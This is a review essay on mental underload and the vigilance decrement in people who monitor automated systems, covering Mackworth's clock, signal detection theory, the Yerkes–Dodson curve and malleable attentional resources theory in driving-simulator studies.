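# Mental underload in people who monitor automation, and the inverted-U relation between workload and detecting failures

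## What it means to have too little to do while watching a machine

Supervisory monitoring is watching an automated system in order to step in when it fails. Airline pilots do it in cruise flight, operators do it in the control rooms of power stations and chemical plants, and drivers do it in cars that steer and brake themselves. The system works nearly all the time, so the person usually has very little to do. Occasionally there is an automation failure, an event that the automation should have handled but did not, and the person has to notice it and act, perhaps within seconds. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people perform with machines and at work, have worried about this arrangement for decades because it may leave people poorly prepared to notice a failure and respond.

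The classic statement of the worry is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Bainbridge argued that designers who think of operators as unreliable will automate as much as possible. This leaves operators with the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, plus the job of checking that the automatic part is working. Bainbridge argued that people do this checking badly, for two reasons.

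In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge concluded from laboratory studies of watchkeeping that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. She added that making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

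A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check it. The computer uses more variables, and works faster, than anyone can follow, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. The operator's own skills also fade from disuse, even though operators usually have to take over when something is wrong with the process, which calls for more skill than normal. Bainbridge called the resulting job "very boring but very responsible". She knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process back to manual.

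Only the first reason concerns having too little to do. The second would apply even to a monitor who was wide awake and fully occupied. Her general position has some experimental support. Young and Stanton's *Attention and automation* cites five studies, published between 1969 and 1998, in which people actively controlling a system detected its failures better than people passively watching it. But the early researchers attributed this to the feel of the controls, which gives an active controller information that a watcher lacks. So the advantage of active control does not show, on its own, that idleness makes people worse at detecting failures.

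### Workload and underload

Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022) surveyed hundreds of publications for *Human Mental Workload* and found no universally accepted definition of mental workload. Most definitions compare a task's demands with the resources a person has to meet them. Young and Stanton treat workload as the share of a person's mental capacity that a task takes up. The same number of aircraft on a radar screen can therefore be a light load for an experienced controller and a heavy one for a trainee. Researchers often estimate workload by asking people to rate it, for instance on the six scales of the NASA-TLX questionnaire.

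Unlike overload, where demands exceed capacity, mental underload is a state in which a task that still needs attention demands so little that performance suffers. Mark Young stresses in *Human Performance in the Spotlight* that the demands are exceptionally low, "but they are not non-existent". A night watchman who must stay at the screens may be underloaded, but one who has gone home is not, because he no longer has a task to attend to.

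This definition includes the harm, so the statement that underload impairs performance is true by definition. Evidence is still needed on whether low demand causes monitors to miss failures. No one knows how low demand must be to count as underload, either. Young (2021), in *In search of the redline*, describes the boundary as elusive and raises the possibility that underload is specific to automation. Young (2024), in *Staying in Control*, points out that easy tasks often keep people engaged when they do them by hand. If underload is specific to automation, some feature of watching a machine may matter more than low demand itself.

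Boredom differs from underload because it is a feeling. *The Unengaged Mind* (Eastwood et al., 2012) defines it as "the aversive experience of wanting, but being unable, to engage in satisfying activity". A clerk copying invoices against a deadline can be bored while heavily loaded, and a monitor who is happily planning a holiday may be underloaded without being bored.

Passive fatigue is the tiredness and disengagement brought on by long monitoring with little to do, and it can affect someone who has slept well. Sleepiness comes from too little sleep or from working at the wrong hour, and it impairs performance even without long monotony. A historical review from Dalhousie University, *The vigilance decrement* (2025), notes that the effects of lost sleep show up in a simple reaction-time test lasting only three minutes. Passive fatigue and sleepiness are easy to confuse because monitoring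 can also make people drowsy. According to *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, people whose performance has declined during a watch are vulnerable to both distraction and drowsiness.

Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, define vigilance as the ability to monitor the environment and detect rare but critical stimuli. Vigilance is the ability a person uses to keep watch, whereas underload describes how little the task demands. Researchers disagree about whether keeping watch demands little. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, quotes the psychologists Warm, Dember and Hancock, who concluded in 1996 that underload in vigilance tasks is a myth because keeping watch drains people.

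### Mackworth's clock

The laboratory study of vigilance began with a wartime problem. British airmen searching the Bay of Biscay by radar missed more German submarines the longer they watched. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why, and he built a test about as monotonous as watching a radar screen. Shalev writes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that a six-inch pointer moved around a blank white face one step every second, and the observer had to report when it skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements.

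Detection dropped over the first half hour and stayed low for the rest of the two-hour session. Observers who took a 30-minute break after the first half hour recovered completely. Another group watched the clock while waiting for instructions by telephone. Waiting lowered their performance overall, but their detection rose sharply when they got a call after an hour encouraging them to try harder. Mackworth told a further group to be on high alert and expect more signals while an aircraft on a second display passed through a danger zone, but this made no difference.

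Shalev concludes, much as Bainbridge did, that people cannot sustain performance over long periods. The telephone call is hard to reconcile with this conclusion. One short message improved the observers' watching even though they had no rest, so they could immediately recover at least part of whatever had lapsed.

The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection, or the slowing of responses, as a watch goes on. It is one of the most dependable results in the field, though its size is often modest. Mackworth's observers lost about 10% of their accuracy in the first half hour, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on tank crews from the US National Research Council. *The vigilance decrement* reproduces curves from three laboratories. Detections fell from about 85% to 75% in one, and from around 70% to a little over 50% in the other two. Bainbridge's "impossible" is therefore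 too strong, since these people still caught more than half of the signals.

Performance declines early in a watch. According to the National Research Council chapter, the decline ends 20 to 35 minutes into the watch, and at least half of it occurs in the first 15. *Underload on the Road*, a paper on partially automated driving, similarly reports that most of the decline occurs in the first 15 minutes and that performance levels off over the next 30 to 90. Sometimes the decline appears as slower detection. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, tested 52 men and women for two hours on a simulated radar display with 16 targets, one of which changed about every three minutes. They took significantly longer to notice changes as the session went on.

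Once every three minutes is frequent compared with failures in a reliable system, where a supervisor may wait weeks for one. The half-hour figure describes how quickly people's watching settles to a lower level within one session, so it is a poor guide to how well they watch after many uneventful shifts.

### Four things that go by the same name

Writers on low workload tend to treat several conditions as one. *Low Cognitive Load and Reduced Arousal Impede Practice Effects on Executive Functioning*, for example, describes people under low workload as receiving less information than they could process. They may then lose interest because their arousal is low, slow down, and become distracted. Each of these claims may be correct, but each needs its own evidence.

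Having few actions to take is the most visible form of underload. Mackworth's observers had something to report only once every 100 seconds on average, but they had a movement to inspect every second, so they had to keep watching even when they had nothing to report.

The evidence is fairly clear that people monitor less well when there are few failures to find. In the experiments that the National Research Council chapter reviews, people detected signals less accurately and more slowly when signals were rarer. People who had trained with frequent signals also did better later on, whatever the signal rate in the later test. But when routine events come more slowly, people detect more signals and their performance declines less, even when experimenters hold constant the proportion of events that are signals. A quieter display can therefore improve or worsen monitoring, depending on whether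 routine events or failures have become scarce, and more activity on the screen doesn't necessarily keep a monitor alert.

Low arousal and low engagement are states of the person. Arousal is the general level of bodily and neural activation, from drowsy to agitated. Task engagement is the energy, interest and concentration a person puts into the task. Engagement can be low even when arousal is not. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on a phone. Young cites the crash as a case of underload. Someone following a television show has stimulation and need not be drowsy, but is engaged with the show instead of the task.

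In a real control room, all four conditions tend to occur together, so finding that operators miss failures there does not by itself show which condition is responsible.

### Failing to see and declining to report

A count of missed signals also doesn't show whether a failure looked like normal running to the watcher, or whether the watcher half-noticed it and decided it was probably nothing. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. Gawron explains its four outcomes: a hit (reporting a failure that is present), a miss (not reporting it), a false alarm (reporting a failure when there is none) and a correct rejection (reporting nothing when there is none).

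The theory assumes that normal running and failure each produce a spread of impressions in the observer, two bell curves that overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the curves, in units of their standard deviation. The response criterion is the point beyond which the observer will report a failure. One measure of it is β, which states how many times likelier an impression at that point is under a failure than under normal running. To obtain d′, one converts the hit rate and the false-alarm rate to positions on a standard bell curve (z) and subtracts:

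d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Suppose that at the start of a watch someone detects 80% of failures and raises false alarms on 10% of normal events. Their sensitivity, d′, is 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1. An hour later, hits have fallen to 60% and false alarms to 4%, so d′ is 0.25 − (−1.75), or about 2.0. The watcher now misses 40% of failures instead of 20%, but can still tell a failure from normal running almost as well as before. The response criterion, β, has risen from about 1.6 to 4.5, which means the watcher has mainly become less willing to respond. If false alarms had stayed at 10%, the same drop in hits would have lowered d′ to about 1.5, a real loss of sensitivity.

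A stricter criterion can be sensible. Gawron calculates the best value of β by multiplying the ratio of normal events to failures by the stakes on a normal event (the value of a correct rejection plus the penalty for a false alarm), then dividing by the stakes on a failure (the value of a hit plus the penalty for a miss). If one event in a hundred is a failure and the stakes are equal, the best β is 99, and a rational watcher rarely reports a failure. If the stakes on a failure are 50 times as high, the best β is about 2, and the criterion of the watcher in the example is too strict. Part of the vigilance decrement may therefore come from people learning how rare the signals are.

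Lapses of attention complicate these measures, which matters a good deal for underload. Suppose the watcher keeps the original standards but pays no attention for a quarter of the time. Hits fall from 80% to 60%, as before, and false alarms from 10% to 7.5%. The formula now gives a d′ of about 1.7 and a β of about 2.7, as if the watcher had become less sensitive and more cautious, when the only change was the lapses of attention. *The vigilance decrement* warns of this confusion.

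Researchers have disagreed about how to explain the decrement since 1963. By the late 1970s, most thought it was mainly due to a stricter criterion, and that sensitivity fell only when events came fast and observers had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found a loss of sensitivity in the great majority. Thomson and colleagues replied in 2016 that many modern tasks produce almost no false alarms from the start, so the false alarm rate has no room to fall and a change in criterion can look like a loss of sensitivity. Newer analyses estimate lapses of attention separately. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, these analyses consistently find a stricter criterion and lapses of attention, but do not consistently find a loss of sensitivity.

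None of this yet explains why people monitoring automation miss failures. They miss some when they have nothing to do except watch, but there is strong experimental evidence that they also miss them when other tasks keep them busy. Neither idleness nor busyness alone can explain both results. The oldest proposed explanation is that performance is best at some middle level of load or arousal and gets worse above or below it.

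## Theory: arousal and the Yerkes–Dodson law

Textbooks call this idea the Yerkes–Dodson law, after a study of mice, and draw it as an inverted U, with arousal on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis. If the law holds for monitoring, it explains why idle and busy people both miss failures. Idle monitors would be to the left of the peak and busy ones to the right.

### The 1908 experiment

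Yerkes and Dodson (1908), in *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation*, asked whether stronger electric shocks make mice learn faster. Each mouse faced two passageways, one white and one black, and had to enter the white one. If it started to enter the black one, the experimenter shocked its feet. Each mouse had ten tests every morning until it had chosen correctly for three days in a row. Its score was the number of tests it needed before its errors stopped, so a low score meant fast learning.

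Yerkes and Dodson expected mice to learn faster with stronger shocks until the shocks began to injure them. In the first set of tests, though, the medium shock worked best. They then made the black passageway much darker, so that the mice could easily tell the two passageways apart, and the strongest shock worked best. When they made the passageways hard to tell apart, a fairly weak shock worked best.

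| Telling the passageways apart | Mice at each shock strength | Shock strengths (units) | Average tests needed to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 135, 195, 255, 375, 420 | 82.5, 65, 50, 55, 42.5 |
| Medium | 4 | 125, 300, 500 | over 187, 80, 155 |
| Hard | 2 | 135, 195, 255, 375 | fewest at 195 |

Yerkes and Dodson concluded that the harder the discrimination, the weaker the shock that produces the fastest learning. Their evidence is thin, because they spread only forty mice over twelve combinations of shock and difficulty. They acknowledged that with three shock strengths they might have missed the best one in the medium set, and they attributed the irregular result at 375 units in the easy set to the small number of mice. To avoid injuring the mice, they never gave the easy group a shock as strong as the 500 units that had slowed learning in the medium group, so learning on the easy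 task might also have peaked at a strength they did not try. According to Teigen's Norwegian retrospective on the law, *En artikkel for alle årstider* (2017), Günther Bäumler reanalysed the data in 1994 and found doubtful support for the published conclusions.

The Yerkes–Dodson experiment measured how fast mice learned a discrimination under threat of shock. It did not measure arousal or workload, and the mice did not have to watch for a rare event. The closest thing to workload was the difficulty of the discrimination, and overall, the mice learned harder discriminations more slowly. If difficulty is treated as workload, the original data show no inverted U.

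### How shock became arousal, and arousal became workload

For decades the paper received only occasional citations, mostly from psychologists writing about the best level of punishment, drive or motivation. Inverted-U curves then became fashionable in the 1950s.

Hebb (1955), in *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)*, gave the horizontal axis its modern meaning. Physiologists had recently found a system in the brain stem that keeps the rest of the brain awake. Hebb therefore proposed that anything a person sees or hears both carries information that guides behaviour and helps keep the brain active enough to use information. Without this background activity, a signal reaches the sensory cortex and goes no further. Hebb called the background activity arousal and equated it with drive in general. As Teigen describes the resulting curve, a person with too little arousal is inattentive,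 and one with too much is overwhelmed and unable to act. Hebb's curve plots the ability to handle information against arousal, whereas Yerkes and Dodson had plotted speed of learning against the strength of a shock.

His evidence included an experiment on extreme monotony. Researchers paid students $20 a day, far more than they could otherwise earn, to lie down and see, hear and touch almost nothing. The students were content for perhaps four to eight hours, but then they wanted almost any stimulation. Some repeatedly asked for a recording of an old stock-market report. The students said they could no longer follow a connected train of thought, and they did worse on problem-solving and intelligence tests. Because they had no task for most of the day, the experiment doesn't show how light work affects monitoring.

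Hebb did not base his curve on Yerkes and Dodson's mouse experiments. According to Teigen, the psychologist Hans Eysenck cited the 1908 law to support his theory of personality, and later textbooks merged Hebb's and Eysenck's ideas and credited the result to Yerkes and Dodson. Eysenck's colleague P. L. Broadhurst revived the law in 1957 with an experiment in which he held rats under water for different lengths of time before they swam, to vary their motivation. *Cold comfort firm* (Corbett, 2013), a critique of management theory, points out that Yerkes and Dodson never claimed to have found a law.

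In 1959 J. A. Easterbrook offered an explanation for the right side of the curve, proposing that people and animals use a narrower range of cues as emotional arousal rises. At first they drop irrelevant cues, which helps, but as arousal keeps rising they drop cues that they need. Easy tasks depend on fewer cues, so attention can narrow further before performance suffers. This would explain why the mice learned harder choices best with weaker shocks. The performance measure had changed again, from learning to the breadth of attention. On this account, an over-aroused control-room operator would stare at one gauge and miss a change in another. At low arousal, Easterbrook's idea implies that people take in too much, including irrelevant cues, whereas in Hebb's account the signal hardly registers.

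Donald Broadbent's *Decision and Stress* (1971) brought the argument closer to monitoring by drawing on experiments with long, repetitive tasks. The experimenters changed people's arousal with loud noise, sleep loss and incentives. Noise tended to impair the performance of people who had slept, but it reduced the impairment caused by a night without sleep. This is expected if performance peaks at a middle level of arousal, because noise would push a rested person past the peak and bring a sleepy person back towards it. The combined effect of noise and sleep loss is better evidence for such a peak than a simple comparison of quiet and noise, because the theory requires the same noise to help one group and hurt the other. Broadbent nevertheless concluded that a single scale of arousal could not explain all the results, and he proposed two mechanisms.

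Kahneman (1973), in *Attention and Effort*, linked arousal to the amount of attention a person has. His example is a schoolboy made drowsy by his teacher's voice, who "has less attention to pay", unlike a boy reading a detective story in class, who has enough attention but directs it at the wrong thing. Kahneman treated effort as a special kind of arousal that depends on what people are doing, unlike arousal from noise or drugs, which act on people from outside. In his model, the demands of a task largely determine how much effort people put into it, so an undemanding task leaves much of their potential capacity unused. Malleable attentional resources theory (MART) builds on Kahneman's link between arousal and attention, and holds that capacity itself shrinks when demand falls.

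Kahneman's treatment of effort as a form of arousal allowed workload to replace arousal on the horizontal axis, because people put more effort into demanding tasks. This step depends on what effort means, and *Is attention really effort?* (2018) argues that Kahneman never clearly defined it. Later writers still made the substitution. *Underload on the Road*, for example, prints a curve with cognitive load on the horizontal axis, passive fatigue on the left and fatigue from overload on the right, and compares it to the Yerkes–Dodson curve. This newer curve is about how busy a driver should be, and neither of its axes matches those of the original, which showed how shocks affect learning in mice.

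### A broad middle instead of a peak

In *A Dynamic Model of Stress and Sustained Attention* (1989), Peter Hancock and Joel Warm proposed a different curve. They regarded the task itself as the main source of stress for someone who must sustain attention. The curve's horizontal axis runs from too little stimulation to too much. Over a broad middle range, people adapt by trying harder, changing their strategy or tolerating some discomfort, and their performance hardly changes. Near either end they can no longer compensate, and performance drops steeply. People lose comfort first, then the ability to keep up their performance and finally, at greater extremes, physiological stability.

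Hancock later called this shape the extended U. In *From the Inverted-U to the Extended-U*, Hancock and Ganey (2003) argued that it should replace the Yerkes–Dodson curve, partly because the idea of a single scale of arousal had failed.

The difference between the two shapes matters when designing a monitoring job. If performance has a single peak, almost every monitor would do better with slightly more or slightly less to do, whereas if it has a plateau, extra work helps only the minority near its lower edge. The plateau also implies that monitors may feel bored and strained well before they begin to miss failures, so complaints about a dull job would be an early warning rather than proof of poor detection. The idea that people compensate is plausible and fits the sharp recovery of Mackworth's observers when a telephone call urged them to try harder. But the model does not specify how little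 work is too little, so it is no easier to test than the curve it was meant to replace.

### Why the inverted U is hard to refute

Karl Halvor Teigen made the best-known criticism of the law in 1994. He showed that psychologists had used the same curve to relate many different causes, including punishment, drive, anxiety and stress, to equally varied effects, from memory to problem-solving. When he later checked who had cited his article, he found that most had cited it as evidence for the law, including one who called the law a basic law of nature.

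In *From law to folklore*, Corbett (2015) goes further and concludes that the law "has no basis in empirical fact". He argues against the belief that managers can improve people's work by putting them under stress. In his earlier article, Corbett cites Muse, Harris and Feild's review of research on stress and job performance published between 1975 and 2000. Only two papers, 4% of the sample, supported the inverted U, while 46% found that performance fell as stress rose.

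These figures undermine the right side of the curve, where moderate stress is supposed to be beneficial, but they provide little evidence about underload. Corbett himself explains that the standard questionnaires had no questions about boredom or having too little work, and that researchers tended to study police officers, nurses and soldiers. Studies that didn't measure underload could not have found a decline on the left side of the curve.

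There is also more evidence for the law than Corbett's conclusion suggests. *Cognitive, Endocrine and Mechanistic Perspectives on Non-Linear Relationships*, which defends the law, lists later replications in cats, rats and people, though it acknowledges that some of the 1908 groups had only two mice. But Hancock remarked, as Teigen reports, that the inverted U "never saw a data set it could not explain". Because the curve can fit almost any result, agreement with it is weak evidence for the law.

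An experiment that compares only two levels of workload cannot test the inverted-U relation unless the peak can be located independently, because every possible result fits the curve. Suppose people monitor an automated process with or without a second task. If they catch more failures with the second task, the result can be attributed to underload without it. If they catch fewer, it can be attributed to overload from the second task. If they catch the same number, the two conditions can be placed on opposite sides of the peak.

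Adding a third level of workload helps to test the inverted U, but only to a limited extent. Ignoring ties, performance at low, medium and high load can be ranked in six orders, and a curve with one peak rules out only the two in which medium load gives the worst performance. In two others, medium load gives the best performance, as an inverted U predicts. In the remaining two, performance rises or falls steadily with load, and a defender of the curve can argue that all three loads were on the same side of the peak.

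A proper test of the inverted U needs at least three levels of load and a measure of load that does not depend on performance. Without such a measure, the experimenter infers underload from poor performance and then uses it to explain that same performance. The experimenter should also predict roughly where the peak will be. Performance must then rise over the lower loads and fall over the higher ones. A significant quadratic term in a regression does not establish this, because a curve that rises and then levels off can also produce one. The conditions should differ only in load, which is hard to arrange because a second task also takes people's eyes off the first.

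Yerkes and Dodson met some of these requirements better than many people who cite them. They set the strength of the shock independently of how well the mice learned and used three to five strengths for each level of difficulty, but they tested too few mice.

### Evidence from the brain

Neuroscientists have since found stronger evidence that a middle level of arousal is best. Gary Aston-Jones and Jonathan Cohen set out the leading account in *An Integrative Theory of Locus Coeruleus–Norepinephrine Function* (2005). The locus coeruleus, a small cluster of cells in the brain stem, releases norepinephrine across much of the brain. This chemical affects how readily neurons respond. The cells fire steadily, and also in short bursts when something important happens.

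Recordings from monkeys that had to respond to occasional targets showed how the two kinds of firing are related. When background firing was very low, the monkeys were drowsy and inattentive. At a moderate level, the cells fired strong bursts in response to targets and the monkeys performed well. When background firing was high, the bursts weakened, and the monkeys became distractible and raised more false alarms. Performance plotted against background firing formed an inverted U. Researchers can measure background firing without looking at performance, unlike the horizontal axis of the textbook law.

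Researchers usually estimate arousal in people from pupil size. Lola Beerendonk and colleagues (2024, *PNAS*) compared pupil size with performance in several tasks in which people had to detect or distinguish faint sights or sounds. In both vision and hearing, performance was best at middling pupil sizes and worse when the pupil was small or large. They also reproduced this curve with a model of a brain circuit in which arousal acts on two types of inhibitory neuron. The results are good evidence for a curve like Hebb's, in which arousal affects how well people use information. The University of Amsterdam (2024) presented them as compelling evidence for the Yerkes–Dodson law, but they do not support the 1908 conclusions about shock and learning.

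Another study from the same year is closer to monitoring because it concerns sustained attention. In *Strategic stabilization of arousal boosts sustained attention*, Jan Willem de Gee and colleagues (2024) trained mice to listen for a particular feature in a stream of sound and varied the reward for detecting it. The mice performed best at intermediate arousal, again measured by pupil size, and kept their arousal closer to that level when the reward was high. Animals can therefore partly control their arousal, and motivation affects how well they do so. Something similar may have happened to Mackworth's observers after the telephone call, though he did not measure their arousal.

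This evidence concerns arousal and does not establish an inverted U for workload. In Beerendonk's experiments, arousal varied spontaneously while the task stayed the same. Applying the result to a control room would require showing that light work lowers an operator's arousal enough to cause missed failures. Participants also made decisions every few seconds, far more often than an operator has to deal with a failure. Pupil size is also an imperfect measure of arousal because, as Kahneman noted, the pupil widens with mental effort too.

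Light work may not lower arousal. Aston-Jones and Cohen proposed that high background firing frees an animal to look for something better to do when a task stops being rewarding. Watching a reliable machine is very rarely rewarding. Hemmerich and colleagues similarly suggest that long watches with little reward may lead people to disengage or turn their attention elsewhere. They also argue that the vigilance decrement is a failure to keep attention on the task, and is not itself a fall in arousal. One underloaded person may thus be half asleep while another is restless and looking for distraction. This would put them on opposite sides of the arousal curve despite the same workload, so a stimulant such as coffee might help the first and make the second worse.

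## Theory: does attentional capacity shrink when demand falls?

Mark Young and Neville Stanton, who study how automation affects drivers, looked for a more direct link between easy work and poor performance that would hold whether the person was drowsy or restless. In *Automotive automation* (1997), they had found that drivers' workload fell as a simulated car took over more of the driving. They connected underload to attentional capacity in a conference paper, *Size matters* (2000), and in 2002 named the idea malleable attentional resources theory (MART). According to MART, a person's attentional capacity shrinks when a task demands little and grows again when demand rises. Someone who has been watching a machine do nearly everything would then have too little attention available when it fails, even if they could normally handle the failure easily.

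Much of the argument about MART depends on whether the claim is meant in its strong or weak form. In the strong form, which Young and Stanton defended in 2002, capacity follows workload directly. They accepted that workload and arousal often move together, but pointed out that other things, such as the body's daily rhythm, also affect arousal. They also saw it as an advantage that MART did not rely on effort or motivation as explanations. In the weak form, people have less attention available for an undemanding task, but the reason may be low arousal, low effort or something else. By 2021 Young had moved towards this position, remarking in an interview that the shrinkage "could also be related to arousal". The weak form is easier to believe, but it adds little to Kahneman's older model, in which capacity already depended on arousal.

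### What the theories predict when automation fails

Applied research on attention usually assumes that capacity is fixed. It may vary with age or mood, but it does not change from one minute to the next because a task has become easier. Some fixed-capacity theories describe a single pool of attention. Christopher Wickens's multiple resources theory describes several, such as separate pools for seeing and hearing, and two tasks interfere most when they draw on the same pool. In both kinds of theory, performance stays at its best until demand approaches capacity and then declines, so having too little work cannot harm it.

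Some invented numbers show how the predictions differ. Suppose two equally able people each have a full capacity of 100 units. One drives by hand, which takes 60 units, and the other supervises a fully automated car, which takes 20. Both then face the same sudden failure, which takes 80 units to handle. If capacity is fixed, both can cope, and the supervisor might even do better, having more in reserve when the failure begins. If MART is correct, capacity has already adjusted to the earlier workload, perhaps to 90 units for the driver and 50 for the supervisor. The driver can still cope, but the supervisor falls 30 units short.

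Young and Stanton considered this the most important prediction of the theory. It also gives them an inverted U without the arousal curve. Performance is best at intermediate demand, because shrunken capacity limits it when demand is low, and the task exceeds even full capacity when demand is very high. They compared this with an existing explanation of the arousal curve, in which rising arousal increases attention but reduces working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time. MART replaces arousal with workload in the first half of that explanation, so attention increases as workload rises.

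However, the theory explains poor responses to failures better than it explains missed failures. It is mainly about the jump in demand that follows a failure, so it can explain why a supervisor who has noticed a failure handles it badly. But if capacity shrinks to fit the task, and the task is to watch for failures, enough capacity should remain for watching. Explaining missed failures therefore requires a further assumption, such as that capacity shrinks below what watching requires, or that recognising a failure takes far more attention than following normal operation. Young lists missed cues among the effects of underload, but they do not follow from shrinking capacity alone.

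### The founding experiment

Young and Stanton (2002) reported the first test in *Malleable attentional resources theory*. Thirty people drove a simulator for ten minutes at each of four levels of automation. *How low is too low?*, a chapter in their later book, lists the levels as manual driving, adaptive cruise control (which keeps the car's speed and its distance from the car in front), automatic steering, and both systems together.

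The drivers also did a second task at their own pace when the driving allowed. They looked at a pair of figures, mentally rotated one and pressed a button to show whether the two were the same. Psychologists often use a second task like this to estimate how much capacity the main task leaves spare. Young explains that mental rotation suits driving because it competes for the same visual and spatial resources.

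Drivers gave more correct answers when the car controlled both speed and steering than when they drove manually. A fixed-capacity theory explains this easily: automation took over part of the driving, so drivers had more capacity left for the figures.

Young and Stanton then looked at how long the drivers had needed to produce these answers. They coded the gaze of 20 of the 30 drivers and calculated what they called the attention ratio:

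attention ratio = correct answers on the second task ÷ seconds spent looking at it

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a driver gives 100 correct answers during the manual drive and spends 125 seconds looking at the figures. Her ratio is 0.8 correct answers per second. During the fully automated drive she gives 200 correct answers but looks at the figures for 400 seconds, so her ratio is 0.5. She gives twice as many correct answers on the second task when the car is automated, but fewer for each second she spends looking at it.

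The real drivers also had a lower ratio of correct answers to looking time when workload was lower. They gave more correct answers then, so their looking time must have grown by an even larger proportion, if the 20 drivers with coded gaze were typical of all 30.

Young and Stanton took the falling ratio as a sign of shrinking capacity. When the imaginary driver looks at the figures during a manual drive, she has to keep part of her mind on the road. If her capacity were fixed, she could give the figures more attention when the car drives itself, so she should solve at least as many per second of looking. If she solves fewer, she seems to have less attention to give. The drivers gave more correct answers when the car drove itself, but that alone would have raised the ratio.

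### Does a falling ratio mean less capacity?

The simplest alternative explanation is that the drivers took their time in the automated drive. Suppose the imaginary driver always needs 1.25 seconds of looking to solve a pair of figures. In the automated drive, her 200 correct answers account for 250 of the 400 seconds. She spends the other 150 resting her eyes on the screen, checking answers before pressing the button, or pausing before the next pair. Her ratio still drops from 0.8 to 0.5, but her capacity has not changed. In the manual drive she could not safely linger, because looking at the figures took her eyes off the road.

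Young and Stanton introduced malleable attentional resources theory (MART) as the converse of the saying that work expands to fill the time available. But the original saying would explain their result without any change in capacity. This explanation is especially likely when the task is self-paced.

Gaze is also an imperfect measure of attention. During a manual drive, someone might glance at the figures and finish rotating them mentally after looking back at the road. Looking time would then understate the time spent on the task, making the manual ratio too high. During an automated drive, someone might stare at the figures while thinking about something else, making the automated ratio too low. Both errors would create or exaggerate the difference that Young and Stanton found.

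Young and Stanton did not measure arousal, and drowsy drivers would also solve figures slowly, so the experiment cannot separate the strong form of MART from the weak one. It also cannot rule out that the drivers made less effort. Other researchers had already proposed that people doing easy work fail to match their effort to the task, or that they adjust their effort to keep performance at a personal standard. Young and Stanton replied that MART is simpler because it rests on the theory of attention alone. That would be a good reason to prefer MART if effort were not needed to explain other results, but the telephone call that revived Mackworth's observers suggests that effort is needed. If some of the drivers had been offered a bonus for fast, correct answers and their ratio had gone straight back up, they probably had the capacity all along.

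The original experiment did not include an automation failure either, so it did not test the theory's main prediction. Young and Stanton acknowledged this and said the logical next step was to stage a failure.

Driving didn't get worse as workload fell, either. Young has since answered this objection by arguing that performance on the main task can remain steady under both moderate load and underload, because both are within the driver's capacity. That is reasonable, particularly when the car is doing the steering, but it is hard to reconcile with Young and Stanton's 2002 claim that capacity limits performance across nearly the whole range of demand. They also expected that shrinking capacity could make people worse at subsidiary tasks, but the drivers in their experiment gave more correct answers on the second task, and only the ratio pointed to a loss.

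Drivers solved more pairs of figures when the car drove itself, so they clearly had some spare capacity. This also counts against a later, stronger claim by Stanton, Young and Walker. In *The psychology of driving automation*, they argued that drivers relieved of work by automation are unlikely to have any spare capacity, because capacity is tied to demand. A more defensible claim is that automation frees less attention than one would expect from the amount of work it removes.

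If even that is correct, it complicates research on workload. Experimenters who use a second task to compare two main tasks assume that the main task's demands and the leftover capacity add up to the same total each time. Under MART, that total changes. More correct answers on the second task would still indicate an easier main task, but would no longer show how much easier it was. Young and Stanton accepted this and concluded that many earlier experiments might need reassessment.

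### Repeating the measurement

*What's skill got to do with it?*, another chapter in Young and Stanton's book, extends the first experiment to four levels of driving skill, each at four levels of automation. Skill had little effect on the workload drivers reported, but it did change how automation affected their performance on the second task. With few exceptions, the attention ratio fell along with workload at every skill level.

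This makes it unlikely that the original result was due to chance or specific to experienced drivers. It is weaker evidence that attentional capacity shrinks when demand falls, because the repeat experiment used the same measure, and both learners and experts can spend longer on a puzzle when they have time to spare.

The timing of the capacity loss may be more revealing. In *The decay of malleable attentional resources theory*, Young and Stanton (2006) plotted capacity during an automated drive. Underloaded drivers lost a significant amount within the first minute. This surprised Young and Stanton, because they had expected capacity to take some time to adjust. The "decay" in the title refers to attention, and they still supported the theory.

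If the loss of attentional capacity was real, a supervisor would be at a disadvantage almost as soon as the automation took over, and keeping shifts short would do little to prevent it. The vigilance decrement is slower, with most of it developing over the first 15 minutes of a watch, so something other than MART would have to explain why performance keeps falling after the first minute.

But the speed of the loss fits at least as well with the simpler explanation that drivers choose to spend their time differently. Young and Stanton did not expect capacity to shrink so fast, whereas a driver who realises that the car is steering itself can immediately start taking more time over the figures.

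Recovery matters just as much to someone who suddenly has to take control. In 2021 Young estimated that attention takes tens of seconds, perhaps a minute, to recover enough for the person to cope. In 2024 he said that recovery was still being investigated, that designers of automated cars hoped for 10 to 15 seconds, and that full re-engagement took up to a minute. Such a delay would be dangerous whatever its cause, but shrunken capacity is only one possible cause. A driver who has not been following the traffic also needs time to find out where the other cars are, even with plenty of attention available.

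### Tests in which something goes wrong

In *Back to the future*, Young and Stanton (2007) came closer to testing the theory's main prediction. They timed how quickly skilled and unskilled drivers braked in a simulator under two levels of automation. Reaction times seemed strikingly longer than in earlier data from manual driving.

Young describes a failure of this kind, in which the car in front slows down but the automated car does not, so the driver has to notice the problem, take over and brake. Skilled drivers responded better than less experienced ones and were less likely to crash. Young attributes the difference to the skilled drivers' braking habit, which they had built up over years and which works without conscious thought. This fits MART, since a habit that needs little attention should still work when attentional capacity shrinks.

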